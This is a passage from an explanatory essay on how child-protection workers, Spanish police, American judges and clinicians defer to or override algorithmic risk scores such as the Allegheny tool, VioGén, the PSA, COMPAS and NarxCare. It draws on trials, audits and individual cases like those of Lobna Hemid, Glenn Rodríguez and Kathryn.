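Randomised trials rule out other causes better than comparisons of the years before and after a tool arrived, and two counties besides Douglas have run them. For *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a child protection agency in Larimer County, Colorado, gave its social workers access to a risk score for some cases but not others. Access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Injuries are a better measure than removals from home, because child protection officials do not decide who gets hurt.

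The workers achieved this without following the score. According to an early analysis of the trial, those who could see it became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. One explanation, which Rittenhouse and colleagues draw from the pattern of results, is that the score summed up the family's history and freed workers to concentrate on the allegation. If so, seeing the score led them to pay more attention to what a person had told them. The trial also narrowed racial gaps, but only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black.

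Supervisors in Northampton County acted on the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals in which some supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. When supervisors had the score, children with the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for the others. New reports of mistreatment fell, and racial gaps did not appear to widen. Reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom people had reported.

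Whether people defer to a risk score depends on more than the score itself. Seeing a score had almost no effect in Douglas County, moved workers away from it in Larimer County and moved supervisors towards it in Northampton.

### The case against scoring families

*The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the version of the Allegheny tool in use in 2021, criticizes giving a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. If a caller reports neglect of a five-year-old who scores 5, and the child's siblings score 10 and 18, the screen labels the family "high-risk" although the five-year-old's score is low.

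The developers set the scale so that about 15% of children would score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) that at least one scored that high. The real figure is lower because siblings share much of their history. In the ACLU's data, the county's rule labelled 33% of households with a Black member high-risk, compared with 20% of other households, and differences in the number of children did not account for the gap.

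The audit also criticizes the use of facts that count permanently, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. A mother may have been released without a conviction and stayed out of trouble for fifteen years, but the jail record still counts, and nothing she says can change that. When the ACLU retrained the model without these facts, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The county could apparently drop them with almost no loss of accuracy, at least by the measure the model's developers used.

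The county's defenders compare the tool with how workers made decisions before it. According to the 2024 review, workers without the tool investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. This comparison measures risk by the tool's scores, so it shows that the workers disagreed with the tool, not that they were wrong. The results on errors and hospital visits are better evidence for scores of this kind. But they don't resolve the ACLU's objections to particular design choices, since a tool can improve on unaided workers and still treat some families unfairly.

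### VioGén and the women it grades

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to track women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer interviews the woman and fills in a form. The 2019 version had 35 questions on matters such as weapons, threats and jealousy. Officers may also use what they learn from witnesses and records. The software adds up the answers, weighting some more heavily than others, and until recently returned one of five grades of danger: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The grade determines how much protection the police provide, from occasional phone calls to constant surveillance.

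Officers can raise the grade but cannot lower it. They are often said to accept it in 95% of cases, a figure the consultancy Eticas repeated in its 2022 audit. The news and research organization AlgorithmWatch traced that figure in 2020 to a 2014 study, so it is much older than the current system. It also overstates how far officers defer, because officers who think a grade is too high must accept it. And since officers' own answers produce the grade, they should agree with it fairly often even without deferring to it.

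In 2024 The New York Times described the case of Lobna Hemid, a mother of four who lived near Madrid. One night in January 2022 her husband broke up a wooden shoe rack and beat her with one of the pieces. At the police station, an officer went through the 35 questions, and VioGén graded her risk as low. The police accepted the grade, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released from custody the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed Hemid, who was 32, to death and then killed himself.

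According to the Times, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén had assessed the women. The newspaper examined judicial reviews of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had graded 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. These deaths are a serious reason to examine the system, but to work out how often it is wrong, one would also need to know how many women with low grades came to no further harm and how many with high grades were attacked.

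The Times also reported that about 83% of the 92,000 active cases had one of the two lowest grades. Among the women killed, the share was 56%. If the grades had no predictive value, the two shares would be about the same. On these figures, women with higher grades were killed at almost four times the rate of the others, even though the police protected them more closely. The comparison is rough, because the killings span many years and the active cases were counted at a single moment. It suggests that the grades help predict which women will be killed, but that most of those women will still have low grades and get the least protection.

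VioGén's designers mainly tested whether it predicts further violence, which is much more common than murder. Juan José López-Ossorio and colleagues reported in 2016 that an earlier version of the form had an AUC of 0.71 for new violence within three months. According to ministry figures in the Times, about 8% of women graded negligible risk and 14% of those graded low risk later reported further harm. An officer who sees only "low" on the screen could easily miss that it means about a one-in-seven chance of more violence.

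### What a form can lose

When a woman reports abuse to the police, an officer turns her account into answers that the software can score. "Was a weapon used?" is easy to answer if the man had a knife, but harder if he had a piece of a shoe rack. A yes or no also can't convey that the beatings have become more frequent, or that he has started to wait outside her work. If the officer leaves something out, the risk grade may contradict what the woman said even if the software processes every answer correctly.

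She may also leave things out herself. Police often interview women within hours of an attack, when they may be in shock, afraid of what their partner will do, or worried about losing their children. Most of the women Eticas interviewed for its audit reported problems with the questioning. An officer who hears her hesitate learns something that isn't on the form, and can raise the grade because of it.

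In 2004 Alex Heckert and Edward Gondolf found that adding women's own perceptions of risk to known risk factors improved predictions of repeated assault. But in Jacquelyn Campbell's research on American women whose partners killed or tried to kill them, only about half had realized they were in danger of being killed. An officer therefore has good reason to take a woman's fear seriously even if VioGén grades her risk as low, but less reason to be reassured by her calm if the grade is high.

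In January 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2, which abolished the "negligible" grade, so every woman who enters the system is now graded at least "low" risk. The 95% figure and the 55 deaths date from the older system, so they don't show how officers use the new one.

### What makes people override a score

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County | VioGén |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the score | Public records | Public records | Officer's answers on a form |
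| Other information | The allegation and the full records | The allegation, records and group discussion | The interview and other evidence |
| Freedom to override | In either direction, with a supervisor's approval for high scores | In either direction | Upwards only |
| What staff did | Investigated 66% of "mandatory" cases | Changed two decisions | Kept about 95% of grades |

The figures in the last row cover different sets of cases, so they don't rank the three groups by how much they trust the machine. The Allegheny figure covers only cases that the screen marked for investigation, while the Spanish figure covers every grade. The Allegheny figure also varies between studies. Cheng and colleagues, whose data ran five months longer, found that supervisors closed the cases of 21% of the children marked for investigation.

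Still, workers overrode scores more often where they had evidence that the score left out. Workers in both American counties had heard an allegation that the software had not used, and had formed a view before they saw the score. A Spanish officer has already entered much of the evidence into the form, so the grade can seem to reflect everything the officer knows. An officer who raises the grade also takes responsibility for extra protection that the software did not recommend, and the police force may have few people to spare for it.

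The default in Allegheny County instead pushes workers towards investigation. It seems to have made their decisions more consistent, but it also led them to investigate families whose scores were wrong. VioGén's rule that officers can't lower a grade similarly protects women when an officer takes violence too lightly, but a woman whose grade is too low still depends on an officer choosing to raise it.

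The counties, staff and decisions differ in too many other ways to show how much each of these features matters. Spain could learn more by asking officers to record their own risk grade and the woman's estimate of her danger before the software displays its result. Later reports of violence would show which of the three was most accurate, and how often officers abandoned a correct judgement because of the software.

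## Do judges defer to risk scores about defendants?

Unlike Spanish police officers, who cannot lower the risk grade that VioGén gives a woman, American judges can generally depart from a defendant's risk score in either direction, and they often do.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the records-based score described earlier, uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. It produces scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to convert the scores into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). Two defendants with the same scores may therefore get different recommendations in different places.

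The risk score does not include the defendant's own account, but the judge can still hear it at a bail hearing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that a defence lawyer may describe the defendant's job and family there.

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, draws on both the criminal file and an interview, so the defendant's own word becomes part of the score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes a COMPAS report as three bars, each on a scale of 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, in general and violently. Northpointe treats the weight of each interview answer as a trade secret, so a defendant who admits to using drugs cannot tell how much the admission raised his score.

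Researchers who test the PSA usually compare its scores with two outcome labels. "Failure to appear" means a court issued a warrant because the defendant missed a required court date. "New criminal activity" means police arrested or cited the defendant for an offence that can carry a jail term. Someone who fled the state and someone whose bus broke down both get the first label if a court issues warrants for them. The second label applies to innocent people whom police arrest, but not to guilty people they never catch. Neither event can happen while a defendant is in jail, so the labels don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

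### What Kentucky's judges did with a recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score and made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. If judges had always complied, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the law's early effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

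The economist Albright used the same change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information in a score. Kentucky already had the scores, so if judges cared only about predicted risk, adding a recommendation should have made no difference. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off for the lenient recommendation, before and after the state introduced it. The recommendation increased lenient bail by 50%. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, because Albright measured the terms judges set, and some defendants stay in jail whatever the terms.

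Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges a defense against public criticism. If someone they release then commits a violent crime, they can answer that the official recommendation was to release.

Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. This pattern resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in one of their Dutch experiments. Part of the gap could have other causes, because judges also know things that the score omits, such as details of the current charge.

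### Two randomised trials

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the number in effect decided at random whether the judge would receive the PSA. The trial ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of its cases, about 40% of the total, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024). Imai and colleagues report a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. In both trials, the researchers knew what the PSA recommended even when the judge did not.

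| Share of all cases | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended against it | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

*"Release" means that the judge did not require cash bail. Some of these defendants stayed in jail for other reasons.*

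In both places, judges disagreed with the PSA in about six fewer cases per hundred when they had seen it. They still went against it in a quarter of cases in Dane County and half in Utah. The Dane County judges set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the PSA, so it had more influence on which defendants had to pay than on how many. The PSA's true effect may be larger than measured, because a judge who sees it in half of all cases may start to think along the same lines in the other half.

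The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended, while those in Dane County were more lenient. In Utah, judges made the first decision at a computer, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal record they chose to look up and, in half the cases, the PSA. Being able to hear defendants may have made the Dane County judges more lenient, but the two places also had different judges, defendants and rules for turning scores into recommendations. The researchers also didn't compare the judges' departures from the PSA with what defendants had said, so a Dane County judge who released someone against the PSA's recommendation may have believed the defendant or simply thought the charge trivial.

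### Do the departures improve decisions?

Nobody can observe how a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved outside. The random assignment in Dane County gets around part of this problem. If each group contains the same number of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released, the researchers can compare the groups without knowing that number. They can count the defendants in each group who were released and stayed out of trouble. If the counts were 650 when judges saw the PSA and 600 when they did not, judges would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on 50 fewer people with the PSA.

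Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA made no significant difference to judges' errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a violent arrest. They also estimated that following the PSA in every case would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the Dane County judges' decisions did. It would also have produced more errors overall for violent arrests, which followed in only about 5% of cases. Even when the researchers treated one missed offence as being as bad as 100 unnecessary bails, the data did not clearly favour the PSA. But when they examined the overrides separately, they concluded that judges did not necessarily override the PSA in the right cases.

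Earlier work had suggested that software could do much better than judges. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that a machine-learning system could have reduced crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people. Their model was far more complex than the PSA's nine-item formula, and they simulated its decisions instead of testing them in court. The two results concern different tools, so a judge would need to know which kind of score she is using.

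Imai and colleagues object that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, not how cash bail would change that. Two defendants may be equally likely to reoffend if released, but bail might stop one and have no effect on the other. A third might stay out of trouble if released but reoffend because of bail, for instance after losing a job while in jail. In Utah, the researchers found that the more harmful one considers cash bail itself, the stronger the case for giving judges the PSA, because judges who saw it were less harsh.

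The Utah judges may still have noticed something the PSA did not capture. Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release, but whose judges had not seen the score, 14.0% of those given cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those not given it. But the bail itself may have affected these rates, by keeping some people in jail for a time or disrupting their lives.

Virginia's judges used risk scores for a different decision, how to sentence people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety. In an earlier version, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges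 were also systematically lenient towards young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who gives a 19-year-old less time than the score suggests may still accept that the defendant is likely to reoffend.

Interviews also suggest that judges defer to risk scores selectively. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan's (2025) study of pretrial hearings, judges tended to defer to scores on minor charges and doubt them on serious ones. If so, an average rate of agreement hides this difference, and scores count least in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in eight jurisdictions, points out that the officers who administer the assessments can also override the results, so some scores have already changed by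 the time a judge sees them.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery at a car dealership that left an employee dead. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes his attempt to get parole in New York 26 years later. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, had not broken a prison rule for ten years, and had a job and a place to live waiting for him. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him. One of its main concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct."

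New York's version of COMPAS used a prisoner's official disciplinary record. For question 19, the prison employee completing the form also had to say whether the person appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The employee answered yes for Rodríguez. Since Northpointe kept the weights secret, Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. He found a man whose answers matched his except on question 19. Another prisoner's score had fallen from 8 to 1 when an employee changed that one answer from yes to no.

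Rodríguez complained, and in September a prison official agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before his next hearing, but nobody changed it. In January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score and argued that it did not represent who he was. The board eventually granted him parole, and he left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

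The disputed part of the machine's report was one employee's opinion, and the prison's own disciplinary record supported Rodríguez. The board treated the score as a measurement even though that opinion had gone into it. The score also concerned misconduct inside prison, which is a poor guide to how a man will behave with a job and a home outside. The published account comes from Rodríguez and a defence lawyer who opposes secret software, and the board may have had other reasons to refuse parole to someone convicted of murder. But the board named the score as a concern, and the official confirmed the mistake in the letter.

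The philosophers Symons and Alvarado (2022) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* that opaque software can wrong people by lowering their credibility, as well as by making decisions hard to appeal. Rodríguez knew the relevant facts and could explain them, but he could not prove how they affected his score. New York's parole board was still using COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticized its secrecy in an opinion piece noted by Fordham Law News (2023).

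Rodríguez could at least ask the board to release him despite the score. ProPublica reports that a more recent Louisiana law transfers much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER, and that thousands of prisoners have lost the chance of early release. TIGER is based on facts that a prisoner cannot change and does not count efforts at rehabilitation. Under such a law, a prisoner's account of how he has changed cannot help him, even if everyone who hears it believes him.

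### What the court allowed in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he drove it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge told him that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

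On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. He said he was the person best placed to refute the score but could not check it while the formula was secret. He also objected to being judged by the behaviour of a group and to having his gender taken into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On the first, it said that Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how many times police had arrested him, and he could have challenged any wrong answers. That would have only partly helped Rodríguez, who found the wrong answer but needed other prisoners' results to show that it mattered. On the second, the court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, but held that a judge could still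 consider the score along with other evidence. On the third, it decided that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge had relied on his gender.

The court also set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may use it to help assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it must not be the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report to a judge that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

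- Northpointe keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the score.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

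The third warning was based partly on ProPublica's 2016 analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants than white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This is close to the distinction between weighing a machine's report and deferring to it, but it is hard to enforce. A judge who uses the score to help conclude that a man cannot be safely supervised in the community will usually send him to prison, even though the score is not supposed to decide whether he goes there. The sentencing judge said afterwards that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. That may well be true, but the pilots in Mosier's study sincerely remembered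 warning signs that had never appeared, so people's memories of why they made a decision are weak evidence of what influenced them. There is also little reason to expect written warnings to help much, since adding "Verify" to every message did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

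The judge rejected Loomis's account of the shooting as "inconsistent with the facts" and preferred the state's. The COMPAS risk score played no part in that decision. Judges disbelieved defendants in this way long before risk scores existed, which is one reason some people welcome the scores.

### Protection from a judge's intuition

A judge who listens to a defendant may form an impression of his sincerity or remorse, but experiments on lie detection suggest that such impressions are little better than guesses. The judge may mistake fear for evasiveness or believe a practised liar. In *Loomis*, the court quoted its earlier warning about conclusions on human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment." A score based on records ignores a defendant's voice and manner, so it could protect someone who makes a bad impression.

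For that protection to work, judges have to follow the score when their own impression of the defendant is unfavourable. In Kentucky, they were less willing to follow a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black. Albright's results suggest that recommendations helped some defendants by making judges less afraid of blame, which is different from correcting a false impression of the defendant. In Utah, where judges could not see or hear defendants but still had the arresting officer's account, they set cash bail in most of the cases in which the PSA recommended release.

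The argument also fails to account for statements that a judge can check without assessing the defendant's sincerity. Suppose that a woman's record shows a missed court date, and she says that she was in hospital that day. The PSA counts the missed date against her whether or not this is true, but the judge could settle the matter with a discharge letter. If the judge distrusts her own ability to read faces, she has as much reason to ask for the letter as to give little weight to the woman's manner.

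## What happens when a machine contradicts people about their own health or feelings?

Patients have no document to prove that they are in pain or take their tablets as prescribed, so doctors have usually had to decide whether to believe them. Many doctors and pharmacists in the United States now also see a computer-generated score for the patient.

### How NarxCare scores a patient

American states keep registries of prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids and sedatives. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, turns each patient's entries into scores. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare, and patients cannot see it.

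Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains the calculation. For the opioid score, the software counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies and days of overlapping prescriptions, and adds up the doses of opioids and sedatives. It does this for four periods, from the last 60 days to the last two years. It then converts each figure to a number from 0 to 99 that shows roughly how the patient compares with everyone else in the state's registry, and averages the four periods. In the company's example, the averages are 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedatives and 57 for overlaps. Opioid dose counts three times and overlaps count twice:

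(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software adds a 2 at the end and displays 632. Someone who gets large doses from one doctor can have the same score as someone who gets small doses from many.

A separate Overdose Risk Score, also from 0 to 999, compares the patient with people who died of accidental overdoses. It uses nine facts from the same registry, giving the most weight to the total opioid dose over the past year. The 2023 document describes the score as an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death", but the company denies on its web page that it predicts whether a patient will die of an overdose. None of the scores uses anything the patient says or any information about how she takes the drugs.

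### Kathryn's case

In July 2020 a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan went to hospital in severe pain. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) calls her by her middle name, Kathryn. She had endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and for years she had taken opioids when the pain required them. The doctors admitted her and gave her opioids through a drip. On the fourth day a staff member told her she would get no more, mentioning "how high some scores are in your chart" and adding that "it's quite obvious that you need help that is not pain-related." The hospital sent Kathryn home still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

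Kathryn knew she had not misused drugs, and the only other doctor she saw was her psychiatrist. After reading about NarxCare online, she found that the likely explanation was her two dogs' medication. One dog had epilepsy and both had anxiety, and vets had prescribed them opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates. Such prescriptions go into the registry under the owner's name.

If she is right, the registry correctly recorded that pharmacies had supplied the drugs, and the mistake was about who had taken them. A call to the vet could have settled this. But Kathryn couldn't offer this explanation in hospital, because she did not yet know what the scores were based on. Her case is a reason to show patients the entries behind a score before asking them to explain it.

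The published account is Kathryn's own, and nobody has shown how much the dogs' prescriptions raised her scores. The company told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise an owner's scores. Kathryn also took a benzodiazepine for post-traumatic stress disorder, which increases the risk of an overdose when combined with opioids. But overdose risk is different from addiction, and the member of staff inferred addiction from scores that measure neither directly. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians treat such scores as a sign of whether a patient is trustworthy.

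Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, had taken buprenorphine for years. The drug treats opioid addiction and greatly reduces the risk of death, but it is also an opioid, so it can raise a patient's Overdose Risk Score. In 2018 six pharmacies refused to fill his prescription. At a seventh, he showed the pharmacist his LinkedIn profile and described what had happened. She saw that his score was very high, realized that refusing him the drug would make an overdose more likely, and filled the prescription.

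### How often the scores are right

Bamboo Health developed the Overdose Risk Score using data on more than 5,000 overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. It later tested the score in another state using data from 2017 to 2023.

| Overdose Risk Score | Died of an overdose | Did not | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–199 | 210 | 21,000 | 1.0% |
| 200–299 | 90 | 6,000 | 1.5% |
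| 300–499 | 65 | 4,200 | 1.5% |
| 500 or more | 35 | 800 | 4.2% |

*The company rounded the counts. Overdose deaths are much rarer among patients in general than in this sample.*

Patients with the highest scores died about four times as often as those with the lowest, but more than half of the people who died had scores below 200. The company says this is because illegal opioids, which are not in the registry, had become a much larger cause of death. More patients were also taking drugs such as buprenorphine. The company has since developed a new version that it says performs better.

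For the original data, the company reports that the score flagged 57% of the people who died and did not flag 81% of the others, and that 75% of the people it flagged had died. These figures are consistent only if about half of the people tested had died. In the full data, about 1% had died, and at that rate only 3% of the people flagged would have died. In the later test, the score flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who did not, which is barely better than flagging people at random.

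Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from the company's description, using California's registry and a national database of insurance claims. Between 1% and 32% of their models' flags were right, far below the company's 75%. They suggest that the company may have used data or methods it has not disclosed. But different base rates could explain much of the gap. About 1% of patients in the Californian data had the predicted outcome, compared with about one in nine in the insurance data. A score that flagged 57% of patients with the outcome and did not flag 81% of the others would be right in 3% of its flags in the Californian data and 27% in the insurance data. Wang and colleagues also predicted addiction treatment and opioid-related harm instead of deaths, so their results are only loosely comparable with the company's.

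*Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier validation study that compared NarxCare with a questionnaire about patients' own substance use. The study found 17% false positives and 13% false negatives. The false positives were more common among patients who had severe pain or were disabled, retired or widowed. The study took patients' answers as correct, so it cannot show that NarxCare detects misuse that patients hide. Detecting hidden misuse would be a doctor's main reason to believe the score over the patient.

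People with complicated illnesses often see several specialists, which can look like shopping for drugs. Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of the patients who met a common definition of such shopping had cancer. Elizabeth Amirault, who has chronic pain, told KFF Health News that her illness, many operations and various doctors all seemed to count against her (*Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*).

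A rival score built into Epic's medical records software wrongly flags fewer people but misses more than 90% of those it is meant to find. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, followed 704,764 primary care patients for a year. The software flagged 2,665 of them as high risk, and 185 of these had an overdose or received a diagnosis of opioid addiction, as did 2,177 patients it had not flagged. This means 93% of its flags were wrong, even though the score's AUC was 0.815, which is usually considered good.

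### What doctors and pharmacists do with a warning

Bamboo Health warns clinicians not to use its scores as the sole reason for refusing a drug, but an Australian experiment suggests that warnings can still strongly influence pharmacists. In *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?* (Picco, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 598 pharmacists read about invented patients and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to supply an opioid. Australia's warning system differs from NarxCare, but it also draws on prescription records. A red alert about multiple prescribers lowered the rating by 3.8 points, and a red alert about a high dose lowered it by 2.8. No fact about the patient, such as unemployment or depression, changed it by more than half a point. A prescription for four times the dose lowered it by only 0.3.

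An alert covers 90 days of prescriptions, so it may have given the pharmacists new information. The invented patients also could not explain themselves. In their real work, the pharmacists reported that they refused because of an alert an average of 3.5% to 16% of the time, depending on the state.

Fear gives American clinicians a further reason to follow a score, and may lead them to refuse an opioid even to a patient they believe. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) cites a nonprofit organization's claim that clinicians fear prosecution for prescribing to someone with a high score. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), a study based on interviews and observation in clinics, found that doctors saw their patients' scores as a threat to their own careers. Some refused to use the scores, while others anticipated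 them or adapted them to their own practice.

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has warned about automation bias in software that advises clinicians. But it rejected a 2023 petition against NarxCare on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

An accurate addiction-risk score can still be a poor reason to refuse treatment. The economist Angela Kilby told WIRED that the software behind these scores predicts who will become addicted, but not whether refusing the next prescription would prevent it. Ending long-term opioid treatment without a good alternative is associated with nearly three times the risk of dying from an overdose.

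McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, point out that nobody had tested how NarxCare affects patients' health. They contrast it with STORM, the US veterans' health service's system, which shows the reasons for a patient's score and suggests ways to make treatment safer. In a randomised trial, Kiersten Strombotne and colleagues found that requiring staff to review the care of more high-risk patients reduced deaths from any cause by about a fifth over four months. The trial tested warnings that led to a review of the patient's treatment, not warnings that ended it, as happened to Kathryn.

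### Reading pain from a face

Pain is harder to check than drug use because no registry records it. The International Association for the Study of Pain says in its 2020 definition that a person's report of pain "should be respected". It adds that people who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

Software can help assess pain in people who cannot report it, such as babies and patients with advanced dementia. PainChek, a phone app from Australia, films the patient's face for a few seconds and checks for nine movements associated with pain. A carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about things such as moaning, restlessness and injuries. The app counts the positive findings, and 16 or more out of 42 indicates severe pain. In 2017 Mustafa Atee, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeffery Hughes found a correlation of 0.88 between scores from an early version and scores on an established scale that nurses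 complete by watching the patient.

That result shows that the app agrees with trained observers, but both may miss pain in someone who hardly moves. Still, when a patient cannot speak, the app isn't overruling the patient's own word, and the alternative is a carer's unaided guess.

The same technology could also be used to doubt people who can speak. In 2014 Marian Bartlett and colleagues filmed volunteers who either held an arm in ice water or held it in warm water and pretended to be in pain. Even after training, observers could tell real pain from fake with only about 55% accuracy, while software reached 85%. An insurer or a suspicious doctor might find this attractive. But suppose one patient in ten is faking and the software correctly classifies 85% of fakers and 85% of honest patients. Among 100 patients, it would flag eight or nine fakers and 13 or 14 people in real pain, so about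 three in five of those flagged would be telling the truth.

Patients would probably be harder to judge than the volunteers, whose pain was brief and of one kind. Someone who has had back pain for ten years may no longer grimace, and someone else may exaggerate real pain because earlier doctors did not believe her.

### When the X-ray supported the patient

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4, using a system from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more pain on average than white patients with the same grade. A doctor who trusts the grade may conclude that the extra pain comes from something other than the knee, such as stress.

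In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested whether the radiologists' grades were missing something by training a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They trained it on data from 2,877 people and checked the results on 1,295 others, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. The grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the pain that had seemed to have no physical cause therefore corresponded to something visible in the knee. Pierson and colleagues estimated that using the network's readings could roughly double the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for replacement surgery.

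According to *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the researchers built this algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. They also trained it to predict the pain that patients reported, so it did not learn to repeat the radiologists' mistakes. *Assessing Pain Research* calls the result uncommon, because machine learning in medicine more often risks preserving existing disparities.

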